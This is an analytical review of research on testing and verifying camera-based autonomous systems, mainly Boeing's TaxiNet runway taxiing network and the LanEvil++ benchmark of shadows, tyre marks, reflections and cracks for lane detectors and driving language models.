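Boeing's TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, which makes it far too large for the kind of proof that Katz and colleagues carried out. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced both the camera and the network with a table of error rates. They took 11,108 images with known positions, sorted the crosstrack errors into five classes and the heading errors into three, and counted how often TaxiNet's estimate fell into each class. Of the 7,035 images in the straight-ahead class, for example, TaxiNet put 4,748 in the correct class, 2,139 in the class for one side and 148 in the class for the other, so the probability of a correct estimate for this class is 67.5%.

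These rates, together with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, form a *Markov chain*, a process in which the next state depends only on the present state and chance. Software can then calculate the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 m from the centreline or turns more than 35° away from it within a given number of steps.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that checks the network's internal values for combinations that had accompanied large errors on other images. If the guard finds one, the system discards the image and takes another, giving up after ten rejections in a row. The guard passed 82.1% of the images, and the network chose the right heading class for 76% of those, compared with 70% without the guard. The guard also lowered the calculated probability of both kinds of failure.

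Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes independent images from a fixed and representative distribution. Under that assumption, if each image has a 17.9% chance of rejection, ten rejections in a row have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, about 3 in 100 million. But if the guard rejects an image because of a puddle in front of the aircraft, the next nine images may well contain the same puddle, which would make ten rejections in a row more likely.

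In a follow-up, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network classified the heading correctly for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They built a separate Markov chain for each kind of light, ran each for 20 steps at a time, and joined them in different orders. The aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting in the central class for both position and heading.

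| Light in steps 1–20, then 21–40 | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 |
| Drawn afresh at every step from the pooled images | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is ten times the figure for a bright run and little more than half the figure for a dark one. It doesn't match any real run, because daylight doesn't vary at random from one image to the next.

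The same method could handle wet taxiways, with a third chain built from images of puddles. It would need only photographs with known positions, not a generator or equations for reflection. It would need many photographs, however, because the error rates have to be estimated separately for each class of position and heading. If 100 wet images from one class produced no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Even this bound holds only if the images show many different puddles, because a hundred consecutive frames of one puddle would provide far less information.

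## Simulated runway scenes

A flight simulator can supply thousands of images from known positions, and testers can change one feature of the scene and keep the rest the same. Fremont and colleagues tested Boeing's TaxiNet this way in the commercial simulator X-Plane. A program chose the time of day, the weather and the aircraft's starting point, X-Plane drew the view from the wing camera, and TaxiNet steered. Every image in these tests showed a scene that could, at least roughly, exist. Adaptive stress testing also runs in a closed loop, but it alters the pixels after the simulator has drawn them.

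### Six parameters and one requirement

Fremont and colleagues described the scenes in Scenic, a programming language in which the writer can leave some details of a scene open. VerifAI, a toolkit for testing systems that contain neural networks, fills in those details, starts the simulation and scores the result. Six details were open:

- the distance along the runway at the start, up to 2,000 m
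- the distance to the left or right of the centreline, up to 8 m
- the angle to the centreline, up to 30°
- the type of cloud, from six options between clear and stormy
- the amount of rain, as a percentage
- the time of day, between 6 am and 6 pm

Two-thirds of the runs were dry, with all six cloud types equally likely. The rest had between 25% and 100% rain and only the cloud types that go with rain. The lower limit was 25% because X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below that.

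Boeing's requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Since many runs began further away than that, Fremont and colleagues relaxed it: the aircraft had to come within 1.5 m during the first 10 seconds and then stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds. VerifAI turns such a requirement into a number called the *robustness*, *ρ*, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. For this requirement the standard definition reduces to

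*ρ* = 1.5 − (greatest distance from the centreline, in metres, from the tenth second on).

An aircraft that never strays more than 0.5 m after the tenth second scores 1.0, and one that drifts out to 4 m scores −2.5. Because the score measures how badly a run failed, a search algorithm can use it to look for worse runs.

The test was partly blind because the Boeing team first gave the Berkeley team the network without describing its training images, so the testers couldn't aim at known gaps in them. The Berkeley team later learned the training settings, trained its own copy and repeated the tests. The results were qualitatively the same, and the published numbers come from the copy.

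Random sampling was enough to find failures. In about 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2%. The aircraft left the runway in 9.1%, and in the remaining 36% or so it stayed on the runway but too far from the centerline.

These percentages depend on the program's mix of scenes, so they don't estimate how often TaxiNet would fail at an airport. Among the dry runs, storm clouds were as common as clear skies. Few real taxi runs begin 8 m off the line at an angle of 30°, but extreme starting angles and distances caused some of the failures. The percentages are more useful for comparing two networks on the same mix.

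### Finding the causes

Fremont and colleagues first asked whether the network or the controller was to blame. They took the failed runs and repeated them with the aircraft's true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the failures came from the network's errors. (The result clears the controller only when it has perfect information. A controller that averaged the estimates over a few seconds might have survived some of the same errors.)

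They then plotted robustness against each parameter and found that the time of day, the clouds and the distance along the runway had a large effect. They did not single out rain, but the rain parameter sets how hard it rains, not how much water lies on the tarmac, so we can infer little about puddles from its omission.

TaxiNet failed consistently in the early morning, which Fremont and colleagues attributed to dim light. At 8 am the network did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much better under the clouds. Brightness alone could not explain the poor results in clear weather at 2 pm, because TaxiNet did very well at noon. The difference was the aircraft's own shadow, which appears in the images on clear afternoons but not at noon.

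To test this explanation, the researchers fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day. They ran the series once with shadows on and once with shadows switched off in X-Plane. Performance swung up and down through the afternoon as the aircraft's shadow crossed the image, but the swings disappeared when shadows were off. The sun's position and the brightness of the open runway were the same in both series, so this is strong evidence that shadows caused the swings. The evidence that the aircraft's own shadow caused them is slightly weaker, because the switch removes every other shadow as well.

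A tester could not repeat this experiment at a real airport, because no one can remove a shadow without changing the sunlight.

TaxiNet behaved much the same along most of the runway, but runs that began about 1,350 to 1,500 m along it ended far off the runway. The median robustness for those runs was around −30, meaning the aircraft got more than 31 m from the centreline. The airport map shows that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 m, and in the simulated images the intersection hides both the centreline and the edge markings.

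The evidence that the missing lines caused the failures is a matching location and a plausible mechanism. Fremont and colleagues did not paint the lines back in to see whether the aircraft recovered, as a test equivalent to switching off the shadows would have required. Still, this case is the closest their study comes to a runway whose paint is hidden by rubber or water, and it had by far the worst failures. At least for this network, a patch that hides all the lines may well be more dangerous than one that adds a false line.

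### The tyre mark that made no difference

The scene program originally also had parameters for a tyre mark, which a custom plugin drew on top of the runway. Fremont and colleagues dropped the mark because its effect was negligible, and they mention it only in a footnote.

The footnote deserves some weight because it reports one of very few closed-loop tests of a skid mark. It counts against the idea that any dark streak near the centreline will pull a camera-steered aircraft off course. Little else can be concluded from it, because Fremont and colleagues don't define "negligible" or report the number of runs, the range of sizes or darkness, or whether the mark ever covered the centreline.

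The high failure rate without any mark could also easily hide a small effect. Suppose that 2,000 runs had a mark and 2,000 did not, and that about 55% of each group met the requirement. Chance alone could then produce a difference of up to 3 percentage points between the groups. If the mark caused one in fifty of the otherwise successful runs to fail, which is a lot for a system that has to work nearly every time, the success rate would fall by only 1.1 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

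The plugin also drew only one skid mark, whereas on real runways the rubber from repeated landings builds up into a dark band that can cover the paint. Because the researchers removed the skid-mark parameter, their later experiments could not combine a mark with a shadow, a low sun or the intersection.

Other work on TaxiNet may explain why one more mark mattered so little. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) reprints results from an earlier study in which researchers looked for signs of scene features inside the network. They labelled 450 runway images by hand and searched for rules, which are conditions on a few of the network's internal values that hold only when a feature is present. *Recall* is the share of images with the feature that a rule picks out, and *precision* is the share of the images it picks out that have the feature.

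| Feature | Conditions in the rule | Precision on new images | Recall on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skid marks | 4 | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Dark skid marks | 2 | 94.4% | 43.5% |
| No skid marks | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Shadow | 3 | 100% | 69.2% |

So the simulated runway already had skid marks on it. The rule for "no skid marks" failed completely, as one would expect if images without marks were scarce. A network trained mostly on images with skid marks would have learned to find the centreline among them, and an extra one would be nothing new. If this is right, the footnote is about a familiar disturbance, and a network trained on clean tarmac might react quite differently.

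In the earlier study, TaxiNet's estimates were poor on images with dark skid marks or shadows, and many of these estimates broke the accuracy limits of 1 m and 5°. The study compared different images offline, and the darkest marks may lie on stretches of runway that are difficult for other reasons. It may also have used a different version of the network. Even so, its results are reason not to treat the footnote as a general finding that skid marks don't affect TaxiNet.

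A proper test would draw skid marks of increasing darkness and width over the centreline and repeat each run without them. Outsiders can't easily run this test because Boeing owns TaxiNet. Formica and colleagues wanted to repeat the earlier study but had to use handwritten digits and medical images instead.

### Retraining on the simulated scenes

The scene program can also produce training data. Fremont and colleagues used it to generate new random scenes, saved one image from each, and trained new versions of TaxiNet on the same number of images as before, so any improvement came from the choice of images, not their number.

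| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes spread evenly over the parameters | 83% | 0.6% |
| Random scenes with more from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Shadows were no longer a problem for the first two retrained networks, which performed consistently throughout the day and under every type of cloud. Their training needed no special handling of shadows because the random scenes included many clear afternoons.

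The intersection was harder, and the evenly trained network still failed there. The researchers therefore raised the share of training scenes between 1,200 and 1,600 m along the runway from 20% to 50%. With the network trained on this mix, the aircraft rarely left the runway at the intersection, though it still typically strayed several metres from the line. On the rest of the runway, this network did worse than the other two retrained networks.

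A follow-up experiment went badly. The researchers took the network trained on random scenes, which had scored 82%, enlarged its training set by a fifth and trained it further:

- With more random scenes, the score rose to 85%.
- With scenes that an automated search had found to be likely failures, it stayed at 82%.
- With intersection images, it fell to 73%.

The search had worked as intended, since 95% of its scenes lay between 1,200 and 1,600 m. Fremont and colleagues don't explain the drop to 73%. One possible explanation is that an image without visible lines gives the network no sound way to work out its position. Training on many such images would then push it to rely on accidental clues, such as the look of the grass, that produce errors elsewhere. Adding pictures of flooded centrelines to a training set could have the same effect. In that case it would be better for the network to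 report that the line isn't visible.

The researchers tested the new networks on scenes from the same program that produced the training images, so the gains are shown only for that program's clouds, times of day and runway. They also report only one trained network per recipe, and retraining with the same recipe might shift the result by a few points. A gap as small as that between 82% and 83% is therefore not meaningful, though the fall to 73% is probably too large to dismiss. Fremont and colleagues call the remaining 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet is a prototype that Boeing does not intend to deploy.

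### Computing every start that ends off the runway

Random runs find common failures quickly but can miss a failure that occurs only at a particular position and angle. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, set out to map all the failures using *reachability analysis*. This method starts from the states that count as a failure, here those more than 10 m from the centreline, and works backwards to find the earlier states that lead to them.

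They used X-Plane but not Boeing's network. Theirs came from Katz and colleagues at Stanford, and it estimates the crosstrack error *d* and heading error *θ*, which set the turn rate to tan(−0.74*d* − 0.44*θ*) radians per second. (They describe it as a convolutional network, which the small taxi network is not, so it may be a relative and not the same one.)

Let *l* = 10 − |*d*| be the distance left to the runway's edge, which is negative once the aircraft is off it. For each starting state, the method computes *V*, the smallest value of *l* that the aircraft will reach within a set time. In simplified form, it goes like this:

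1. Lay a grid over the possible states, with 101 values each for the crosstrack error, the heading error and the distance along a 150 m stretch of runway. This gives just over a million points.
2. At each point, let X-Plane draw the image, pass it to the network, and store the turn rate that results.
3. Set *V* equal to *l* at every point.
4. Use the stored turn rate to work out where the aircraft will be a moment later. Replace *V* with the smaller of two numbers, *l* at the present point and *V* at the later one.
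5. Repeat step 4 until the moments add up to the chosen time.

The aircraft ends up off the runway from any starting state with *V* ≤ 0. These states form the *backward reachable tube*. The software solves a continuous version of steps 3 to 5, the equation min{∂*V*/∂*t* + ∇*V* · *f*, *l* − *V*} = 0, where *f* describes how the aircraft moves under the network's control.

Step 2 saves time because X-Plane draws the view from each point only once, even though thousands of possible paths pass close to it. The whole computation took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every grid point, at six seconds each, would have taken about 67.5 days.

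From some starts, the aircraft leaves the runway even if the network's estimates are perfect. For example, an aircraft 9 m to the right of the centreline and pointing 28° outwards approaches the edge at 2.3 m/s. With perfect estimates, the controller turns it at about 20° a second, but it crosses the edge after half a second, having turned only 10°. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore computed a second tube for an ideal network that always estimates the aircraft's position correctly. Starts in the real network's tube but outside the ideal one fail because of the real network's errors.

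The method resembles the backward search that Katz and colleagues used, but it does not provide a proof. Chakraborty and Bansal used one image per grid point and interpolated between points, whereas Katz and colleagues bounded the steering over whole cells. The grid points are 22 cm apart across the runway and 1.5 m apart along it, and the tube can miss a jump in the network's output between them. However, sampling made it possible to use full X-Plane images and a larger network than the proof could handle.

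### A marking mistaken for the centreline

The unsafe starts clustered near the runway's edges, where the camera on an aircraft pointing outwards captures little of the runway. More of them were on the right, because the camera is on the right wing and has a poorer view from that side. The unsafe region was also oddly large for aircraft that started 110 m along the runway, to the right of the centreline and at certain angles, which is harder to explain.

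Chakraborty and Bansal picked one of these starts, simulated the run and looked at the images. The network had taken a marking on the side of the runway for the centreline, and it steered the aircraft towards this marking and off the tarmac. They then confirmed the cause in three ways:

- They covered the marking in the images with a patch of the runway's own colour. From the same start, the aircraft now taxied safely.
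- They repeated the run at 9 pm. The marking was too dark to see, and again the aircraft taxied safely.
- They took the night image, pasted the brightly lit marking from the morning into it, and faded it out step by step. The error in the crosstrack estimate shrank as the marking got darker.

The last test is especially convincing because it changes only the brightness of one marking. Together, these results show that a single bright stripe in the wrong place can take this aircraft off the runway in daylight. The stripe in this test was a normal runway marking, but the network cannot distinguish stripes by who or what made them, so a strip of wet tarmac that reflects the sky could plausibly have the same effect, though nobody tested one.

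Darkness helped only at that spot. From some starting positions 190 m along the runway, near the left edge, the aircraft taxied safely in the morning but left the runway at night because the network could no longer detect the centreline. Lower visibility hides the true line as well as the false one, so its effect depends on which line the network was following.

Boeing's TaxiNet seems to have a similar weakness. In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues looked for patterns of active and inactive units inside the network that accompany errors of more than 1 m, then computed which parts of the image had influenced those units. In one series of images, the highlighted region contained a blue line, which they think probably interfered with the estimate. In another series nothing stood out, as if the network had found no useful feature. One pattern that accompanied large crosstrack errors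 held for up to 34 images in a row, and one that accompanied heading errors held for up to 65, which is too long for a controller to average out the errors.

Random testing took 145 runs on average to hit the side-marking failure once, and Chakraborty and Bansal argue that it therefore struggles to find such failures. But at six seconds a run, that is less than 15 minutes of computing, compared with 6.5 hours for the tube. A batch of 4,000 runs would contain the failure more than 25 times. Random testing doesn't map the unsafe region, though, and a common cause is hard to spot in 25 failures scattered among hundreds of others. On the map, the failure appears as an odd bulge at 110 m, which is easier to notice. A person still has to investigate it, because the method finds unsafe starting states automatically but not the reasons for them.

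### A failure detector and a fallback

In the follow-up *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) extended the map to five runways, three times of day, and clear and overcast skies. Extra conditions make a grid grow very quickly, so they trained a neural network to approximate *V* instead of storing it point by point. They looked 10 seconds ahead.

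Unlike Fremont and colleagues, they found that the aircraft's shadow, visible in the evening images, had little effect. The two groups tested different networks, and the way the images are processed beforehand may explain the different results. The software for the network they tested first shrinks and averages the image. If it does this in the same way as the software for the small taxi network, it would remove much of a dark shadow.

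They also used the map to label training data for a *failure detector*, a second network that estimates from each camera image the probability that the aircraft is on course to leave the runway. They labelled images from inside the unsafe region "unsafe" and all others "safe". They trained the detector on 240,000 morning and night images from three runways, and tested it on evening images from those three runways and two new ones.

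A detector would usually raise the alarm when it gives an image at least a 50% probability of being unsafe. To miss fewer failures, the researchers used *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for setting thresholds from examples kept out of training. They ran the detector on a set of such examples, all unsafe images, and chose the threshold that would catch 99.5% of them. This threshold was 1.9%, so the detector raises the alarm unless it gives the image a very high probability of being safe. In the table, recall is the share of unsafe images that set off the alarm, and accuracy is the share of all images classified correctly, both under a clear evening sky.

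| Runway | In training set | Recall, 50% threshold | Accuracy, 50% threshold | Recall, 1.9% threshold | Accuracy, 1.9% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | yes | 98.8% | 95.3% | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Atlanta | yes | 99.4% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Eielson, Alaska | yes | 98.1% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Newark | no | 95.3% | 94.9% | 98.1% | 89.0% |
| San Francisco | no | 99.4% | 84.8% | 99.9% | 72.3% |

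The detector caught at least 98% of the unsafe images at two new airports, which is better than one might expect. In San Francisco it caught 99.9% of them but misclassified 27.7% of all images, and nearly all of these errors were false alarms. At Newark it missed 1.9% of the unsafe images, almost four times the target rate. The guarantee of 99.5% recall holds only for images like those used to set the threshold, which included no evening scenes and no images from either new airport. When Chakraborty and colleagues added images from the test conditions and reset the threshold, average recall reached 99.5% and average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 87.3%.

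For physical disturbances, some of the detector's misses matter more than these averages. Yellow lines on one test runway caused the taxiing network to fail, and the detector predicted these failures poorly because no runway in its training set had such lines. The listed training conditions don't include puddles or rubber deposits either. A detector trained on known failures is therefore least reliable for disturbances that nobody has simulated yet.

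Chakraborty and colleagues compared this alarm with one that goes off whenever the taxiing network's estimate is likely to be wrong, and found that the two flag different states. From some starting states the estimates were far off at first but the aircraft recovered, while from others a small error grew until the aircraft left the runway. The researchers also trained five copies of the network and treated disagreement between them as a warning, but in part of the unsafe region all five gave the same wrong estimate.

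An alarm is useful only if the aircraft can respond to it. One of the two fallbacks tested steers by a simulated satellite position with random errors of about 1 m and 1°, and it shrank the unsafe region considerably. The other slows the aircraft by 0.01 m/s for every image that triggers the alarm, and it cut the unsafe share of starting states by 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83%.

That second figure is probably too optimistic for a real aircraft. In the equations Chakraborty and colleagues use, the turn rate doesn't depend on speed, so a slower aircraft makes a tighter turn. The model Katz and colleagues used includes the wheels, and in it the turn rate falls in proportion to the speed, so the turn stays as wide as before. Slowing down would still give the network more images per metre and might end in a safe stop. But the system processes 25 images a second, so even with a constant alarm, an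 aircraft moving at 5 m/s would take 20 seconds and 50 m to stop.

Chakraborty and colleagues also retrained the taxiing network with images from the unsafe regions at Grant County. The unsafe region shrank by 20%, and the average estimation error in Atlanta fell by 10%, although none of the added images came from there. As in the earlier retraining of TaxiNet, some previously safe starts became unsafe. One of the remaining failures in Atlanta involved a second runway merging from the right, which did not appear in the added images.

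### Later versions of the taxiing test

Researchers still use the taxiing task, mostly to test new methods of analysis rather than new scenes. *SAVER* (2024) adds random noise to every pixel of the shrunken image. From a start 5 m off the line and 10° askew, the aircraft could not get within 1 m of the centreline over the next 100 m with a probability of 90%. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) replaces the aircraft with a Turtlebot4, a small wheeled robot with a colour camera. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a taxiing problem whose images come from the generator that Katz and colleagues trained. None of these studies puts standing water or rubber on the runway.

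In the most relevant advance, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* replaces the generator's abstract latent variables with physical quantities such as lighting. Each has a stated range, so a proof covers a definite set of conditions, for example every light level between two limits. The new generator has about as many parameters as the simplified one that Katz and colleagues used, but it reproduces unseen taxiing images more closely, with a typical pixel error of 0.032 instead of 0.041. The researchers ran their proofs on a different task, in which a car brakes for an obstacle under varying light and weather. Out of 10,000 groups of starting states, they proved 4,677 safe, found failures in 3,498 and left the rest undecided.

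A puddle would be harder to add to this generator than a change in the light. The aircraft's position determines the geometry of the image, and the physical quantities only rescale and shift its brightness and internal features uniformly across the image, which suits dusk or haze. A puddle changes one part of the image, and that part moves and grows as the aircraft approaches, so the generator would also need the puddle's position as an input.

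## Rendered road scenes that test lane detection

A tyre mark is much easier to add to a driving simulator than to a learned image generator, because a programmer places the mark on the road once and the renderer computes its appearance from every camera position. *LanEvil* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the simulator CARLA in this way to test lane detection against cracks, tyre marks, shadows and reflections. The group's enlarged version, *LanEvil++* (2026), adds two newer lane detectors and a set of driving models that answer questions in words.

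### How the scenes are built

LanEvil++ has 94 scenes, which include city streets, highways, junctions, hills and twelve kinds of weather. For each scene, Zhang and colleagues laid out the road, added a disturbance, and sent a simulated car along a fixed route while its front camera recorded 50 to 300 images. They also recorded undisturbed versions for comparison.

The researchers made cracks, repairs and tyre marks by altering the look of the road surface within a chosen outline. The cracks range from a single line to a mesh, some of the repairs are long strips that resemble lane markings, and the tyre marks imitate emergency braking. To make shadows, the researchers placed a fence, lamp post, railing or overhead wire near the road and set the brightness and angle of the sun in CARLA, which then rendered the shadow.

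The three kinds of reflection are glare when the car drives toward the sun, street lamps reflected at night, and light reflected off other vehicles. Some of the glare comes off wet roads, but the category also includes reflections that don't involve water, so its score doesn't measure the effect of puddles alone.

| Category | Types | Undisturbed images | Disturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | 2,600 | 2,600 |
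| Traffic | pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Shadow | street lights, fences, railings, wires | 2,051 | 6,441 |
| Reflection | sun, street lights, vehicles | 4,600 | 17,000 |

Each type comes at five severity levels, which differ in lighting, pattern complexity, how much of the road the pattern covers and similar factors. The levels rank scenes only within a type, so a crack and a shadow at the same level aren't necessarily equally severe. Part of the difference between categories may therefore come from how strongly the researchers drew each one.

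Traffic doesn't really belong in this list because the problem it causes is occlusion. A bus that hides a lane line doesn't look like a line, and no detector can see through it, so the detector should infer the line from its visible parts or report that it is out of sight. A tyre mark can leave the true line in view and add a mark that a detector could mistake for one. Glare can cause either problem, by hiding a line or adding a bright streak beside it. Traffic accounts for 10,000 of the 36,041 disturbed images, so any average over the whole benchmark mixes the two problems.

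### How accuracy and F1 are scored

*Accuracy* is the share of points on the true lane lines that the detector places within 20 pixels. A predicted line counts as a hit if more than 85% of its points are correct. Precision is then the share of predicted lines that are hits, recall is the share of true lines that the detector hit, and *F1* combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

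Under the 85% rule, a small change in accuracy can cause a large change in F1. Suppose a lane has two lines with 20 points each, and a detector gets 18 right on both. Accuracy is 90%, both lines count as hits, and F1 is 100%. If a crack makes the detector get one more point wrong on each line, accuracy drops to 85%, neither line counts as a hit, and F1 drops to zero.

Accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it is computed only over the true lines. If a detector finds both lines perfectly but also reports a skid mark as a third, its accuracy stays at 100%, while its F1 falls to 80% because one of the three predicted lines is false. F1 is therefore the better score for disturbances that imitate lane lines.

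The 20-pixel tolerance also covers a greater width of road at greater distances. LanEvil++ images are 1,280 pixels wide and cover 90°, so 20 pixels correspond to about 0.16 m on a road 5 m ahead, 0.31 m at 10 m and 1.6 m at 50 m. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, point out that neither the 20 pixels nor the 85% has a justification. They add that the scores weight all points and lines equally, although a steering system needs near points more than far ones and the lines of its own lane more than those of the next lane.

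### What the detectors lost

Zhang and colleagues trained seven detectors on 40,000 rendered images that contained none of the designed disturbances, then scored them on the test images. On average, the detectors lost 5.27 points of accuracy and 10.49 points of F1.

| Category | Accuracy lost (points) | F1 lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 2.59 | 3.92 |
| Traffic | 2.96 | 7.20 |
| Shadow | 7.20 | 12.80 |
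| Reflection | 6.95 | 13.39 |

Shadows and reflections did far more harm than marks on the road surface. The researchers name shadows as the most disruptive category. Shadows did lower accuracy the most, but reflections lowered F1 slightly more, and both differences between the two are too small to matter.

The overall averages are a little high because they mix two ways of averaging. For five of the detectors, categories with more images appear to carry more weight, and nearly half of the disturbed images show reflections. For the two newer detectors, the overall figure is the plain mean of the four categories. Using the plain mean for every detector would give average losses of 4.93 and 9.33 points.

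Losses depended heavily on severity. Level-1 images lowered accuracy by 2.51 points and F1 by 6.94, while level-5 images lowered them by 19.07 and 33.89. The overall averages are much closer to the level-1 figures. If losses rise with each level and all these figures are for the same detectors, level-5 images can be at most about 13% of the total, since a larger share would push the average F1 loss above 10.49. The overall averages therefore mostly reflect mild disturbances.

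| Detector | What it predicts | Accuracy, undisturbed | Accuracy lost | F1, undisturbed | F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANet | points, grouped into lines | 88.08 | 7.53 | 83.25 | 14.61 |
| BezierLaneNet | the parameters of a curve | 75.52 | 5.52 | 47.95 | 8.46 |
| LaneATT | shifts from preset lines | 78.85 | 5.32 | 53.80 | 10.85 |
| LaneFormer | shifts from preset lines | 89.98 | 5.29 | 86.11 | 10.43 |
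| CLRNet | shifts from preset lines | 88.21 | 4.72 | 83.40 | 9.51 |
| UFLD | one position per image row | 69.90 | 4.44 | 31.65 | 8.08 |
| SCNN | a label for every pixel | 69.36 | 4.05 | 49.19 | 11.49 |

It is hard to say which design is most robust. SCNN lost the least accuracy but the second-most F1. UFLD lost the fewest points of F1, but its score started so low that the loss was a quarter of it, compared with 11% for CLRNet. LaneFormer and CLRNet look like the best choices, because they scored higher on disturbed images than most of the others did on undisturbed ones.

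In a small follow-up, Zhang and colleagues combined two disturbances in the same scene, with 100 images for each of six pairings. GANet's average loss of accuracy rose from 7.5 points with one disturbance to 8.9 with two, so the second reduced accuracy much less than the first.

All these losses were measured on detectors that had never trained on such disturbances. TaxiNet stopped having trouble with shadows once its training images included enough sunny afternoons, and a lane detector trained on thousands of real fence shadows may likewise lose much less than 7 points.

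### Driving models that answer in words

A *vision-language model* takes images and a text prompt and replies in text. Researchers have adapted such models to describe driving scenes, predict what other road users will do and recommend an action. Zhang and colleagues tested four of them, DriveLM, Dolphins and two versions of OmniDrive, on 1,596 six-frame clips. GPT-4o drafted questions and reference answers, and human experts corrected them. ChatGPT then gave each reply a *GPT score* out of 100 for how well it matched the reference answer in meaning.

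The average score fell by only 2.03 points, and the pattern differed from that of the lane detectors. Shadows lowered the score least (0.56 points), followed by road damage (1.16), reflections (2.85) and traffic (3.26). (The paper's text gives 3.51 for traffic, but the four models' losses average 3.26.) Even at level 5, the average loss was 9.11 points.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of model rely on different things in the images. Another explanation is that the answers depend only weakly on the images. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested this by replacing the images with black ones. On questions about what the car should do next, DriveLM's score fell from 68.71 to 65.24, and Dolphins' score rose from 52.91 to 60.98. Since DriveLM lost only about 3.5 points with no visual information at all, the shadow of a fence should have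 little effect on its score.

The images did matter for some questions. DriveLM's score for predicting what other objects would do fell from 44.33 to 4.70 when it was given a black image. But Xie and colleagues found that many of the twelve models they tested could score well using general knowledge and the wording of the question, with advice such as keeping a safe distance. When human volunteers answered some of the multiple-choice questions, blur, darkness and similar image faults clearly lowered their accuracy but barely changed that of most models, which suggests that the volunteers relied more on the images.

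Two features of LanEvil++ make its language scores harder to interpret. First, the undisturbed and disturbed versions of a clip share the same questions and reference answers, so when the disturbance is an added cyclist, a single reference answer may not fit both versions. This could account for part of the large drop in scores under traffic disturbances. Second, Zhang and colleagues describe the language material as a test set only, but they also report fine-tuning the models on LanEvil++, so the models may have learned the benchmark's style of answer. Scoring the same questions with black images would show how much of each score depends on the images. Without that test, the small drop under shadows is weak evidence that the models' vision is robust.

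### Training with the regions that misled the network

The 2024 benchmark came with a remedy for lane detectors, a training method called Attention Area Mixing:

1. Compute a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the detector's output.
2. Select the hard examples, meaning images on which the detector scored below average.
3. In those images, find regions that had a strong influence but barely overlap a true lane line, and cut out a rectangle around each. The edge of a shadow would be a typical find.
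4. Paste these pieces into other training images and leave the lane labels as they were.

Training now penalises the detector for marking a line at the pasted piece. The 2026 version also cuts out regions that had little influence on the detector. It pastes influential pieces where the detector's attention was low, and pieces with little influence where its attention was high.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on LaneATT and UFLD, which had lost 5.32 and 4.44 points of accuracy to the disturbances. The new version raised accuracy by 4.23 points on average and the old one by 3.76, while standard methods such as blending images or changing their colours added less than 1.5 points. These gains are less impressive if some of the hard examples came from the disturbed test scenes, because the detectors would have been trained on parts of the test data. If all the examples came from undisturbed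 training images, the method taught the detectors something more general.

In the 2024 tests, Zhang and colleagues also trained detectors on images altered by pixel attacks, a standard defence against such attacks. This training lowered accuracy on the rendered disturbances, such as shadows and tyre marks, by 1.45 points compared with ordinary training.

For the vision-language models, the researchers added a learned string of words before every question. They chose the string so that the model would respond to hard examples by saying it will focus on the factors affecting the road, while still answering ordinary examples correctly. Together with the image method, this raised the GPT scores of DriveLM and Dolphins by 3.82 points on average. The disturbances had lowered those scores by only 2.38 and 1.39 points, so at least part of the gain must come from answers that the grader scores higher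 in general.

### From lost points to collisions

Zhang and colleagues measured these gains offline. For closed-loop tests, they connected two complete driving systems to CARLA. OpenPilot is an open-source driver-assistance system that also runs in real cars, including Toyotas, and LMDrive is a vision-language model that drives. Each system drove eight scenes, two from every category, five times each. The car started 5 to 10 m before the disturbance, and the researchers counted a run as a failure if the car moved more than 0.285 m sideways within 2.5 seconds.

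With road damage, OpenPilot exceeded this limit in 92.31% of frames. In the tyre-mark scene, it steered the car into a wall. LMDrive failed in 77.5% of cases with disturbances and 11.25% without, and in a scene with a railing's shadow it hit the side of the road. The 2024 tests also included Apollo, a driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo tends to stop when its software indicates that it has reached a lane line, and it stopped in six of eight scenes.

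A car that reaches the 0.285 m limit is still well inside its lane and far from a crash, since a car 1.9 m wide in the centre of a 3.6 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side. Ordinary steering can also come close to the limit. When Sato and Chen simulated four lane detectors on clean roads, the car strayed about 0.2 m from the lane centre within a second. OpenPilot's 92.31% therefore needs a comparison with undisturbed scenes, which Zhang and colleagues give only for LMDrive, where the difference is large.

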